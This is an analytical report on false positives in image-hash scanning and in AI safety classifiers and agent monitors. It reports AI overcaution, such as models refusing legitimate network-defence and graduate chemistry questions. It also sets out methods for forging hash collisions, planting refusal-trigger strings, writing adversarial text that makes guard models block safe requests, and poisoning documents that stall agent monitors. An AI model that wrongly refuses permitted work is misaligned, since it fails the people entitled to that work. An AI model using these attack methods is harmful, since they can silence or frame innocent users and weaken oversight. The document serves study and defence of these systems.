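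1 − (1 − 2^(−n))^L, or roughly L / 2^n when the result is small.

The two formulas are almost identical, so the paper's percentages still apply if N is the length of the list instead of the number of photos scanned. With 30.7 effective bits and a million listed hashes, about 0.06% of such face pictures would match falsely, or one in 1,700. This percentage doesn't depend on how many photos the service scans. A service that scanned 100 million would get about 60,000 false matches, not the 5.5 million that the paper's figure for a set of that size seems to imply.

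| Software and pictures | Collisions found | Pairs per collision | Chance of a false match with a million hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, faces | 12 | 1.7 billion | 1 in 1,700 |
| PhotoDNA at 150, faces | 1 | 20 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| PhotoDNA at 175, faces | 32 | 640 million | 1 in 600 |
| NeuralHash, Dwyer's varied photos | 2 | 500 billion | 1 in 500,000 |

A list of nine million hashes, the number that NCMEC has shared, would make each of these chances about nine times higher.

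The conversion assumes that the listed images resemble the scanned photos as closely as the photos in the test resemble each other. This is doubtful for the celebrity portraits, since a list of abuse images would contain few pictures composed like a portrait. Apple's test against NCMEC's real hashes gave a rate of about one in 33 million, roughly 20,000 times lower than one in 1,700. Apple may have used a shorter list, and its photographs may have included few faces, so the two tests do not contradict each other. The true rate for a family's photos could be anywhere between these two rates.

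Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel take as some support for their estimates. However, their study estimates how many innocent pictures would match, while Meta's figure probably covers only content the company had already flagged. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) explains that most companies measure errors by the decisions they reverse on appeal.

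### The copies that the software missed

In this test NeuralHash missed about two thirds of the near-duplicates (the paper reports 64.7%, but its formula and counts give 66.3%). A scanner that found nearly all the known abuse images might be worthwhile even if it wrongly matched some faces, but NeuralHash fell well short of that here. The test accepted only identical hashes, whereas Apple's design, according to the researchers, also allowed near matches, which would have caught more copies but produced more collisions.

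The PhotoDNA figures conflict with earlier results. At a threshold of 150, Steinebach found that the software recognised almost 99% of compressed or resized copies, whereas Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that it missed 24% of near-duplicates. Much of the difference may come from what each test counted as a copy. Steinebach made copies by editing a file, while the face set's near-duplicates include separate photographs of a person who had barely moved. A tool for finding copies of known files can reasonably miss some of these photographs.

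Cropping, however, can prevent PhotoDNA from recognising a picture even by the more generous standard. When Steinebach trimmed nine rows and nine columns of pixels from pictures 400 pixels long, the software recognised only 16% of them at a threshold of 150. With 19 of each removed, it recognised none, even at a threshold of 175.

Steinebach found no collisions at either threshold, but these tests were much smaller. One compared 2,000 pictures with each other and the other compared 600 pictures with a collection of 160,000, about 98 million comparisons in total. Even if every picture had been a celebrity portrait, the rate at a threshold of 175 would have produced only about 0.15 collisions in that many comparisons. Steinebach warned that real services check billions of pictures against longer lists and might need a lower threshold.

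### Where "one in 50 billion" came from

PhotoDNA's claimed false positive rate of one in 50 billion goes back to the 2008 list of requirements. In 2011, after Microsoft had deployed the software, Farid gave a higher rate of between one in 2 billion and one in 10 billion, according to iTnews' *Facebook deploys PhotoDNA to scan for child abuse material*. He said the software had scanned two billion images on Microsoft's MSN service without a false match. A case study by ICMEC, an international child-protection organisation, also gives one in 10 billion.

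Farid (2019) repeated the original number in testimony to the US Congress, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, calling it an "expected error rate". Four years later the European Commission described the number as "based on testing", although it cited only that testimony for this.

In a *Safeguarding Podcast* interview with Farid, Fairbrother (2021) listed the original requirements and suggested that they were "set up to fail". Farid agreed, and said that any one of them would have been impossible to meet, then or now, for software meant to recognise any abuse image, including new ones. PhotoDNA had the easier job of finding known images, for which Farid gave the same figure of about one in 50 billion.

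Farid's two billion images, scanned without an error, are the best published evidence for the claim. They show only that the error rate per image is below about one in 670 million, but the rate per comparison is much lower, because each image is compared with many hashes. Microsoft was then using a list of 4,000 hashes on its storage service SkyDrive. If it checked the two billion images against a list of that length, it made eight trillion comparisons, and an error rate of one in 50 billion comparisons would have produced about 160 false matches. PhotoDNA's error rate on ordinary pictures may therefore have been lower than one in 50 billion comparisons.

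Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the true rate is many orders of magnitude higher than one in 50 billion, but they compare that figure with their percentages for sets of pictures, which rise with the size of the set. Per comparison, the discrepancy is smaller. At a threshold of 150, they found one collision in 20.5 billion pairs of faces. If the true rate were one in 50 billion, a test of this size would find at least one collision about a third of the time. At 175, though, they found 32 collisions, while that rate would produce 0.4 on average.

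The 2008 requirement set a limit per image, and PhotoDNA exceeds it on these faces at both thresholds. The estimate at the threshold of 150 rests on a single collision, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 4 billion pairs to one in 800 billion. But even at the lowest rate in that range, a portrait checked against a million similar pictures would have about a one in 800,000 chance of a false match, which is about 60,000 times the limit.

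### From celebrity portraits to real accounts

CelebA consists mostly of posed portraits taken from the front, and more than 70% show white people. Pictures with the same layout are more likely to get similar hashes, so a phone's mixture of holiday scenes, pets and receipts would probably produce fewer collisions, although a phone full of close-ups of one baby might not. The researchers asked organisations that hold CSAM to help them test the software on real abuse images, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted the paper. They argue that faces are a relevant test because abuse images often contain them, but accept that error rates on real abuse images may be somewhat lower.

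The tests also covered only the hashes, without the account threshold, second hash and human review in Apple's plan. Under that plan, one accidental collision would have had no consequences, although the protection is weaker when errors cluster by subject or when someone makes collisions on purpose. Many other services have no such threshold, so a single match can be enough to flag a user. A reviewer would see at once that a celebrity portrait was not child abuse, but by then a stranger would have looked at a private photo. If the company suspends accounts before the review, the user would also have lost access to everything stored there.

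## Experiments with deliberate collisions and planted triggers

Anyone who can run a perceptual hash on their own computer can try to make a collision deliberately. Programmers made collisions for NeuralHash within hours of getting hold of it in August 2021. Others have since found similar attacks on AI services, in which planted text makes a monitor block a user who has done nothing wrong.

### How NeuralHash got out

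Apple had not published NeuralHash, but it had already put a copy on iPhones. A programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found it under disguised names in iOS 14.3, which predated the scanning plan, according to iClarified's *Apple's CSAM Photo Scanner Reverse Engineered, Algorithm Exists in iOS 14.3* (2021). Ygvar rebuilt it to run on ordinary computers and posted the code around 17 August. Soon afterwards, OSnews reported, a user called Cory Cornelius produced a collision between a photograph of a dog and a computer-made image that looked nothing like a dog.

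Apple replied that this was not the final version of NeuralHash. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too, according to press reports collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). By early September a website was showing kitten photographs altered to share the hash of a single dog picture.

Apple could hardly have kept NeuralHash secret for long. It had promised that outside researchers could inspect the scanning code on the phone, and Educated Guesswork pointed out that they would have to extract the algorithm to do so.

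### Why an attacker can steer a hash

A cryptographic hash, the kind used to check that nobody has altered a file, changes completely if a single pixel of an image changes. An attacker who wants a particular 96-bit value can't tell when they are close and can only guess, which would take around 2^96 attempts. A perceptual hash, however, has to stay the same, or nearly the same, when a picture changes slightly. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) argues that this makes image hashes particularly vulnerable, because an attacker can move the hash gradually towards the target through small changes to the picture.

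With a neural network, the attacker can also calculate which changes will help. NeuralHash reduces a picture to 128 numbers that describe its features, then combines these into 96 numbers. Each becomes a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is positive or negative. The attacker can calculate how each pixel affects those 96 numbers, using the same mathematics that developers use to train neural networks. The network's input has about 390,000 colour values, and the attacker needs to get only 96 signs right, so there is usually enough freedom to match the target hash without changing what the picture seems to show.

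Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, measured how often a photograph can be altered to match a listed hash. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the secret list. They then tried to alter each of 10,000 photographs from a large public collection to match the listed hash closest to its own. They succeeded with 90.81% of the photographs, after an average of about 1,190 small adjustments. Most of the altered photographs had patches of odd colour, some conspicuous but many hard to notice. Their visual similarity to the originals averaged 0.96 on a standard scale where 1 means identical.

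The long list made the task easier. If hashes were random, the closest of 20,580 would differ from a photograph's own hash in about 29 of the 96 bits, whereas a single listed hash would differ in about 48. An attacker who knew only a few listed hashes might fail more often or have to distort the photographs more. But the researchers did not choose photographs that suited the attack, and expected that doing so would improve the results.

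A forged match might also fail on the victim's phone. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* quotes a note in which Ygvar warned that different devices compute slightly different hashes for the same picture, because rounding errors build up over the network's 200 or more layers.

Hashes that don't use neural networks are vulnerable too. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) credits Prokos and colleagues with forcing matches in PhotoDNA and PDQ, Facebook's image hash. These attacks matter more in practice than the one on NeuralHash, because companies do scan with PhotoDNA, and some act on a single match. Offenders can also exploit the same weakness by altering a listed picture until it no longer matches.

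### Framing someone with thirty pictures

A forged match harms an innocent person only if it passes the system's other checks. Under Apple's plan, an attacker would have had to obtain a hash on the list, create about thirty matching pictures, and get them into the victim's iCloud library. A reviewer would then have had to mistake them for images of child abuse.

To cause a deliberate collision, an attacker needs a hash that is on the list, and Apple encrypted the list so that it could not be read from a phone. However, Struppek and colleagues note that someone with a large enough collection of abuse images could compute their hashes, and some would probably be on the list. Apple's two-organisation rule would make any given image less likely to be on it. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) claims that collisions are impossible in its own system, which encrypts the hashes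 and trains the network to resist altered pictures. Encryption stops people from stealing the hashes, but anyone who has a listed picture and can run the hash function can still compute its hash.

The attacker would have to possess child abuse images to frame somebody else for possessing them. A person willing to do that could plant the real images instead. The advantage of a forged picture, as Educated Guesswork explains, is that the victim might keep and upload it. Few people would do that with an image that was obviously child abuse.

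Forging the thirty pictures needed to reach Apple's threshold would be the easy part of an attack. At the success rate that Struppek and colleagues achieved, about 33 attempts would produce 30 forgeries. Apple had calculated its threshold on the assumption that false matches are independent accidents, which doesn't hold for planted pictures. Educated Guesswork concludes that the calculation "doesn't work at all for the adversarial case". The attacker might not need thirty different hashes, because thirty harmless pictures with the same listed hash would be enough if Apple's servers counted each picture separately.

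The programmer Hector Martin suggested that the police could send a suspect more than thirty colliding pictures and then demand the suspect's photos from Apple. Readers of *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* objected that Apple's servers would unlock only the matching pictures, which the police already had. They also pointed out that Apple would scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so receiving a picture in a message would not be enough. Others replied that WhatsApp can automatically save received pictures to the phone's photo library. Some thought that AirDrop, Apple's wireless file sharing, did the same, but several found that it asked for permission unless both devices belonged to the same person. A partner or colleague who could unlock the phone could therefore have planted pictures more easily than a stranger.

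Pictures made to collide with NeuralHash would also have to match Apple's second, secret hash before any reviewer saw them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, doubted that this second check was part of the original design, since Apple's first description did not mention it. The check could still work, because attackers could not practise against a hash that ran only on Apple's servers, and Apple could replace it without updating any phones. But if the two hashes relied on similar features, a picture that falsely matched on one might also do so on the other. Educated Guesswork speculated that the second hash would resemble NeuralHash in structure and argued that Apple should publish figures on how much the two overlapped.

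On the day news of the collision spread, Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow ran the colliding pair through CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates pictures to words. Out of 10,000 common words, CLIP placed "dog" among the closest to the real photograph, and words such as "generated" and "computed" closest to the forgery. Dwyer argued that fooling both CLIP and the hashing network with one image would be much harder. That is plausible, but he tested only one crude forgery, which was not designed to fool CLIP, so the test can't show how much harder it would be.

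Apple said that a human reviewer would recognise a forgery, leave the account open and pass the case to its engineers. This is convincing when the forgery is a harmless picture, such as one of a kitten. A reader commenting on *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021) concluded that the only dangerous forgeries were those that also looked like child abuse to a reviewer. Legal pornography with young-looking adults might qualify, since the reviewer would see only a reduced copy. But the victim would be much more likely to notice and delete such pictures than pictures of kittens. NCMEC, which holds the original abuse images, could discover the forgery by comparing it with the image it matched, but Apple would already have closed the account.

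An attacker could also try to overwhelm the reviewers. Another of Schneier's readers guessed that a single device could send Apple a few million false matches a day. If Apple responded by ignoring such devices, offenders would try to get their own phones ignored. The second hash would probably remove most crude forgeries before reviewers saw them, so the danger depends on how well that hash works. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a similar attack on text moderation. The attacker writes harmless messages that repeatedly set off a detector for manipulated text, until the moderators stop trusting the detector and the company abandons or retrains it.

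Apple cancelled its plan, so nobody has tested the whole sequence on a working system. It looks difficult to carry out, mainly because the same pictures must seem harmless to the victim and illegal to the reviewer.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that someone could cause false matches without planting anything, by altering an image before it goes on the list so that its hash matches an innocent picture. Everyone who already had the innocent picture would then have a match. Struppek and colleagues feared that governments might instead spread altered political photographs and use the matches to identify people who saved them, even if the hash itself had no hidden second purpose. Apple answered that its reviewers would reject any picture that did not show child abuse, so a government would have to coerce them as well.

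### A test string that stopped Claude

Because Anthropic's classifiers also check what Claude reads, an attacker can try to trigger them by leaving text where somebody else's assistant will find it.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* included a test string that always caused a refusal, so that developers could check that their programs coped when a classifier stopped Claude partway through an answer. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string also worked when an outsider put it in a support ticket, a web page or a group chat. Programs commonly send the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, so one copy of the string could block every later request until somebody removed it.

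According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a Wikipedia editor used the string in early 2026 against Tom, an AI agent built on Claude that had been writing articles in breach of the site's rules, and the agent fell silent. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post by the agent, gives more detail. Somebody had put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and every scheduled session that fetched the page stopped. The logs recorded usage-policy violations instead of errors, so the agent appeared to be doing something wrong. Its operator first removed the Wikipedia task, which didn't help, and finding the real cause took twelve hours. The operator then filtered the string out of incoming text and cleared what earlier sessions had stored.

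The editor had a reason to stop the agent, since Wikipedia does not allow AI to write new articles. But the flags were false positives under Anthropic's rules, because the talk page contained nothing dangerous.

Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and its current *Handle streaming refusals* page no longer includes it. The page still warns that refusals will continue until the developer removes or rewords the text that caused them, and it now recommends retrying on another model. It also notes that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a developer who watches only for errors will miss it.

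Anthropic deliberately built this string as a switch, so its success is weak evidence about whether ordinary text can fool a classifier. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik expected safety-related words to be less predictable as triggers because their effect depends on context.

### Short texts that block safe requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether text added to safe requests could make monitors refuse them. They assumed that the attacker could change the victim's prompt template, the wording that an application adds to every request. The attacker might do this by exploiting a flaw in the application or by persuading the victim to download a doctored template.

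Their software started from an openly harmful request and repeatedly altered and shortened it, keeping versions that still triggered the monitor but looked less harmful. The researchers then added the result to safe questions on general topics, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. They mainly targeted Vicuna, an open model, and Llama Guard, a family of classifiers that anyone can download, but also tried two of OpenAI's models. "Full access" in the table means the attacker could examine the model's internal workings, as Struppek and colleagues could with NeuralHash.

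| Target | Attacker's access | Safe requests blocked, text at the end | Text at the start | Text at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Full access | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

In these tests, attackers with full access to Llama Guard 3 needed only about 35 to 40 characters of planted text. Banning a list of toxic words made the text slightly longer, but it still blocked 97.6% of requests when placed at the end. Newer versions of the classifier did worse. Averaged over the paper's seven full-access settings, the attack blocked 76% of safe requests on the first Llama Guard and 93% on the third. Short questions were easier to block than long ones.

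The results for OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons about requests, but GPT-4o does not produce a separate chain of reasoning before it answers. They also measured whether the model itself refused, so the figures are weak evidence about the separate classifiers that now protect commercial services. Text they developed against Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 block 65.8% of safe requests but made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7%, so an attack on an open classifier may not work on an unrelated system, though all of these models are now old.

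The researchers tried two existing defences. Both weakened the attack but also made the monitor perform much worse, with sensitivity below 30% and a false positive rate above 10% on ordinary requests.

They also attacked through training data. Training on ten examples of safe questions followed by refusals made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of safe requests, though GPT-4o refused only 2.3%. In another version, the model learned to refuse when the prompt contained a harmless sentence asking it to follow the instruction. Someone inspecting the template would probably not find that sentence suspicious. With this trigger, the refusal rate rose to 77.8% for GPT-3.5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o.

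### Attacks through pages that agents read

An attacker without access to the victim's template may still be able to plant documents that the victim's assistant will read. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) studied systems that look up documents before answering. The researchers wrote "blocker" documents, each meant to stop the system from answering one chosen question. The systems retrieved them for the intended question more than 97% of the time and never for unrelated ones. An attacker could therefore block answers on a single subject while everything else appeared to work normally.

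Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, attacked monitors that use a language model to reason about each action before an agent may take it. Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both rely on such monitors. The researchers planted text that imitated the monitor's own safety analysis and added extra risks to list and assess, which made the monitor analyse for far longer than necessary. They developed the text on one open model, and it also worked on eight others, increasing the monitors' output by 13 to 63 times. Six earlier methods increased output by at most 1.2 times, because they used puzzles and other distractions that the monitors mostly ignored.

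In tests with complete agent systems, the longest delays were 18 times the normal time for an agent operating a desktop computer, 36 times for a coding agent, 131 times for a web agent and 148 times for a group of agents working together. When several agents shared a monitor, one poisoned document could also delay agents that had never read it.

A time limit does not solve this problem. If the monitor runs out of time and allows the action, the attacker gets past it. If it blocks the action, an innocent user suffers a false positive, although the monitor never judged the request dangerous. More capable monitors sometimes took longer because they followed the planted instructions more closely.

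Someone other than the user can also be wrongly accused. In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), researchers posted ordinary-looking reviews that falsely claimed honest businesses had safety problems, such as a lapsed certificate. Agents then rejected those businesses and chose the attacker's. The reviews contained no instructions, which are what detectors for planted commands look for. The attack worked on four commercial browser agents reading a live page. The researchers propose that an agent should require independent support for a safety claim before rejecting a business, much as Apple wanted two organisations to submit a hash.

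### What carries over from images

Blocking an AI user is easier than framing an iPhone user would have been. The attacker doesn't need a secret list, because anyone can send text to an AI service and see whether it refuses. Apple's system would have hidden match results even from the phone itself. Anthropic's refusals now also name the type of violation suspected, which helps attackers as well as honest developers. The victim doesn't have to save anything, since agents fetch public pages by themselves. One flag is enough to trigger a refusal, and no human reviews it first.

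It is harder to get a user banned or referred to the police when a person reviews the case. The meaningless strings that Zhang and colleagues produced would probably not convince a reviewer that somebody was planning an attack. An openly harmful request might, depending on where it seemed to come from. If the record shows that it came from a web page, the reviewer can clear the user. Text planted in a prompt template is more dangerous because it arrives as part of the user's own message. A reviewer can spot a hash collision by looking at the image, but cannot tell from the words alone who wrote a request for bomb instructions.

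People who share an account also share this risk. In a business account, one malicious customer, or one agent that keeps fetching a poisoned page, could make a penalty more likely for everyone. Frichette describes a milder form in group chats, where one participant could stop Claude from answering everyone else. If OpenAI closes a banned person's other accounts, colleagues or relatives who use them could lose access too. However, there are few documented cases of innocent people being banned through a shared key, device or company account. Even in Tom's case, where the string ended the agent's sessions, the operator kept access to Claude.

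## Test results for classifiers that read prompts, answers and agents' actions

Most false positives on AI services occur when an ordinary question happens to resemble the misuse that a developer trained a classifier to catch, with no attacker involved. One classifier flagged less than 0.1% of requests in live traffic, while another flagged 69% of a set of harmless sentences. These rates differ largely because researchers tested the classifiers on such different material.

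### From written rules to a threshold

Sharma and colleagues describe how Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction. Staff first list harmful and harmless topics in plain language. For chemical weapons, the harmful topics include obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless ones include school chemistry, cooking and fireworks. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers on all these topics. Other software rewords and translates them to add variety, and the developers train a classifier on the results to tell harmful text from harmless.

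Adding examples from the harmless list improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%, probably because they taught the classifier where the boundary between harmful and harmless lay. Anthropic applied the same idea when it revised Fable's biology rules, which now describe harmless uses in more detail. But some rules deliberately cover innocent requests too. The 2025 instructions required the classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, so a novelist explaining an invented language could be flagged.

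Anthropic's first system used one classifier for the question and another for the answer. The answer classifier rescored the answer after every token, and a single score above the threshold stopped it, so a long harmless answer had many chances to be stopped by mistake. For their later probe, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a flag.

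A monitor's false positive rate also depends on the threshold its developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more misuse but blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one that caught the most attacks within limits on false positives that they had fixed in advance. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look harmful.

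### Refusals and computing costs

The prototype that Anthropic gave to outside testers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic because the company had prioritized resistance to attacks. An improved version refused about 1.74%. Another version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons, refused 0.38 percentage points more than the unprotected model, so part of the improvement probably came from narrower rules. That version raised the share of attacks blocked from 14% to 95%, but needed 23.7% more computing.

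Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs, setting the computing cost of the older one at 100:

| Design | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

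The last two designs use little compute because the larger classifier reads only a small share of the traffic. In the third design, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of what it reads. The total is 33% + 10%, or 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on only 5.5%, so the total falls from 43% to 5.5%, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that the researchers measured. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1% of what the model itself needs.

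Anthropic argues that using two steps also reduces refusals for users, because the first check can flag requests more freely when it only passes them on. The table offers limited support for this. Refusals fell by almost half when one classifier began to read the question and answer together, and hardly changed when Anthropic put a check that was cheaper to run in front of it. With the probe, they rose slightly. The main benefit of the two steps seems to be that they made the better classifier affordable to run. The designs protected different models, so small differences between these rates may mean little.

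### Harmless questions that look harmful

Ordinary traffic contains few questions near the boundary between safe and unsafe, so researchers also write tests full of them. One widely used set, XSTest, has 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and 200 unsafe ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses only the safe questions to calculate the rate of wrongful refusals.

Tests that use harmless prompts resembling harmful ones can expose problems that easier tests miss. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences against misuse refused less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. On XSTest, which includes such harmless prompts, they raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points.

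Models that refuse more harmful questions also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 between the two, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless borderline questions. On average, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities.

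A company cannot use these rates to estimate how many of its users will be wrongly refused, because most users rarely ask borderline questions. OpenAI tried a more representative test before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took users' conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final answer to each, and labelled the results automatically. This roughly preserves the real mix of requests. But a sample of ordinary traffic contains very few serious violations, so it is poor for measuring sensitivity.

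### A high score at one violation in 10,000

Many papers rank classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a classifier with an F1 of 97.85%. Its precision was 99.03%, its sensitivity 96.7% and its false positive rate 9.05%.

A false positive rate of 9% is compatible with a precision of 99% only if the test contained about nine and a half harmful requests for every harmless one. The figures fit a set of 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, 19 of which the classifier wrongly flagged. If the sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same and only the share of harmful requests changes, the results are:

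| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90.5% (as in the test) | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| 50% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| 1% | 9.7% | 17.7% |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 0.11% | 0.21% |

If one request in 10,000 were a violation, a million requests would include 100 violations. The classifier would catch about 97 of them and flag about 90,500 harmless requests, so roughly one flag in 940 would be correct. A test set that is half harmful hides this problem because it contains so few harmless requests that even a 9% error rate produces few false flags.

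The classifier would probably do better than this in practice, since the harmless requests in the test imitate attacks and most real ones do not. But its false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, more than 900 times lower than in the test, for half its flags to be right at this base rate. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would require about 30,000 harmless requests with no false positives. The test had only 210, so even for these difficult requests the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 14%.

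Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05% of queries, or five in 10,000. If one query in 10,000 were a violation and the system caught every one, a fifth of its flags would be correct.

### Languages and dialects

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that share words with hate speech, such as one that quotes an insult to condemn it, and hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. The table gives some results for two recent classifiers, PolyGuard and the larger version of Qwen3Guard.

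| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Hindi had the lowest false positive rates, but both classifiers also missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. They probably flagged less Hindi text of every kind because they were less capable in the language. Among the other ten languages, Qwen3Guard's false positive rates differed by at most 8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 6 points in samples of this size. The evidence that protection from hate varies by language is therefore much stronger than the evidence that false accusation rates do.

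The high rates partly reflect the difficulty of the test, and the developers built both classifiers to judge requests to AI models rather than hate speech. People also disagreed about some of the sentences, and French annotators labelled 55% of the harmless French ones hateful.

The evidence of false accusations is clearer for dialect. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. This was partly due to the training data, since the people who labelled it marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when they knew the writer's likely dialect.

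*Not Safe for All* (2026) found similar gaps in newer filters for image generators. One filter, PromptGuard, blocked 43.6% of harmless requests in African American English, 23 percentage points more than in standard American English. Another had a gap of 28 points for Chicano English, a dialect common among Mexican Americans. A method that steers image generation instead of screening the request blocked only 0.6% of the harmless requests in African American English and showed no such gap.

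Some measured gaps between groups come from the choice of test sentences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group they named, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and could have been as small as 0.2. Eight of the 13 false positives contained slurs that members of the group use among themselves, so GLM seems to have reacted mainly to those words and much less to the group. But it would still falsely flag people who use the words in a friendly way more often than everyone else.

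### Chemists and network defenders

Specialists' harmless questions look more dangerous than other people's. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on two sets of exam questions and found a false positive rate of 1.5% on the easier chemistry questions but 26% on graduate-level ones. They also tested 1,000 chemistry questions from real chats. The model refused 3.6% of these, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added on general traffic. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of detection, so more capable classifiers may reduce the problem.

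In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer networks in an American competition. Three models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing weak points before an attacker finds them), 34.3% for analysing malicious software and zero for reading logs. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

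The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the authorisation claim from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have made refusals more likely. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined an authorisation claim with attack vocabulary, but its other percentages imply that there were only about ten of these.

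The overall rate includes vague answers as well as outright refusals. It also measures the models' own refusals, so a separate classifier might do better or worse. Still, the result suggests a company cannot fix the problem by asking professionals to explain themselves in the prompt, because an attacker can type the same explanation. Checking a user's identity or employer outside the conversation would give the monitor evidence that is harder to fake.

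### Monitors that watch the model

AI agents take actions as well as answer questions, so developers also monitor them for misbehaviour. This monitoring checks the model's behaviour rather than the user's, but a false positive still wastes the user's time.

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic gives the monitor the user's messages and the agent's actions but removes the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive excuse can't affect the decision. The monitor's two checks together wrongly block about 0.4% of harmless actions. After a wrong block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way with one retry. The agent stops after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, and waits for the user to step in. If it is running unattended, the program ends instead, so the user can lose a whole night's work to a cluster of false positives.

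Low precision is tolerable because a blocked agent can easily retry. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 2% of auto mode's blocks would be correct, given its sensitivity of 83% and false positive rate of 0.4%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. False positives alone could explain that figure, because at 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block.

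The 0.4% rate also applies only to ordinary work. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the monitor blocked 22 of 111 permitted actions (19.8%) and missed 115 of 142 forbidden ones (81%). This is a second-hand account of a small test, but it suggests that the monitor is much less reliable when the user's permission is unclear. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own data, where in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

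People were worse than the monitor at spotting clear dangers. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests rejected it about 5% of the time. None of the testers were working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, and the experiment did not measure how often the testers or the monitor blocked harmless commands.

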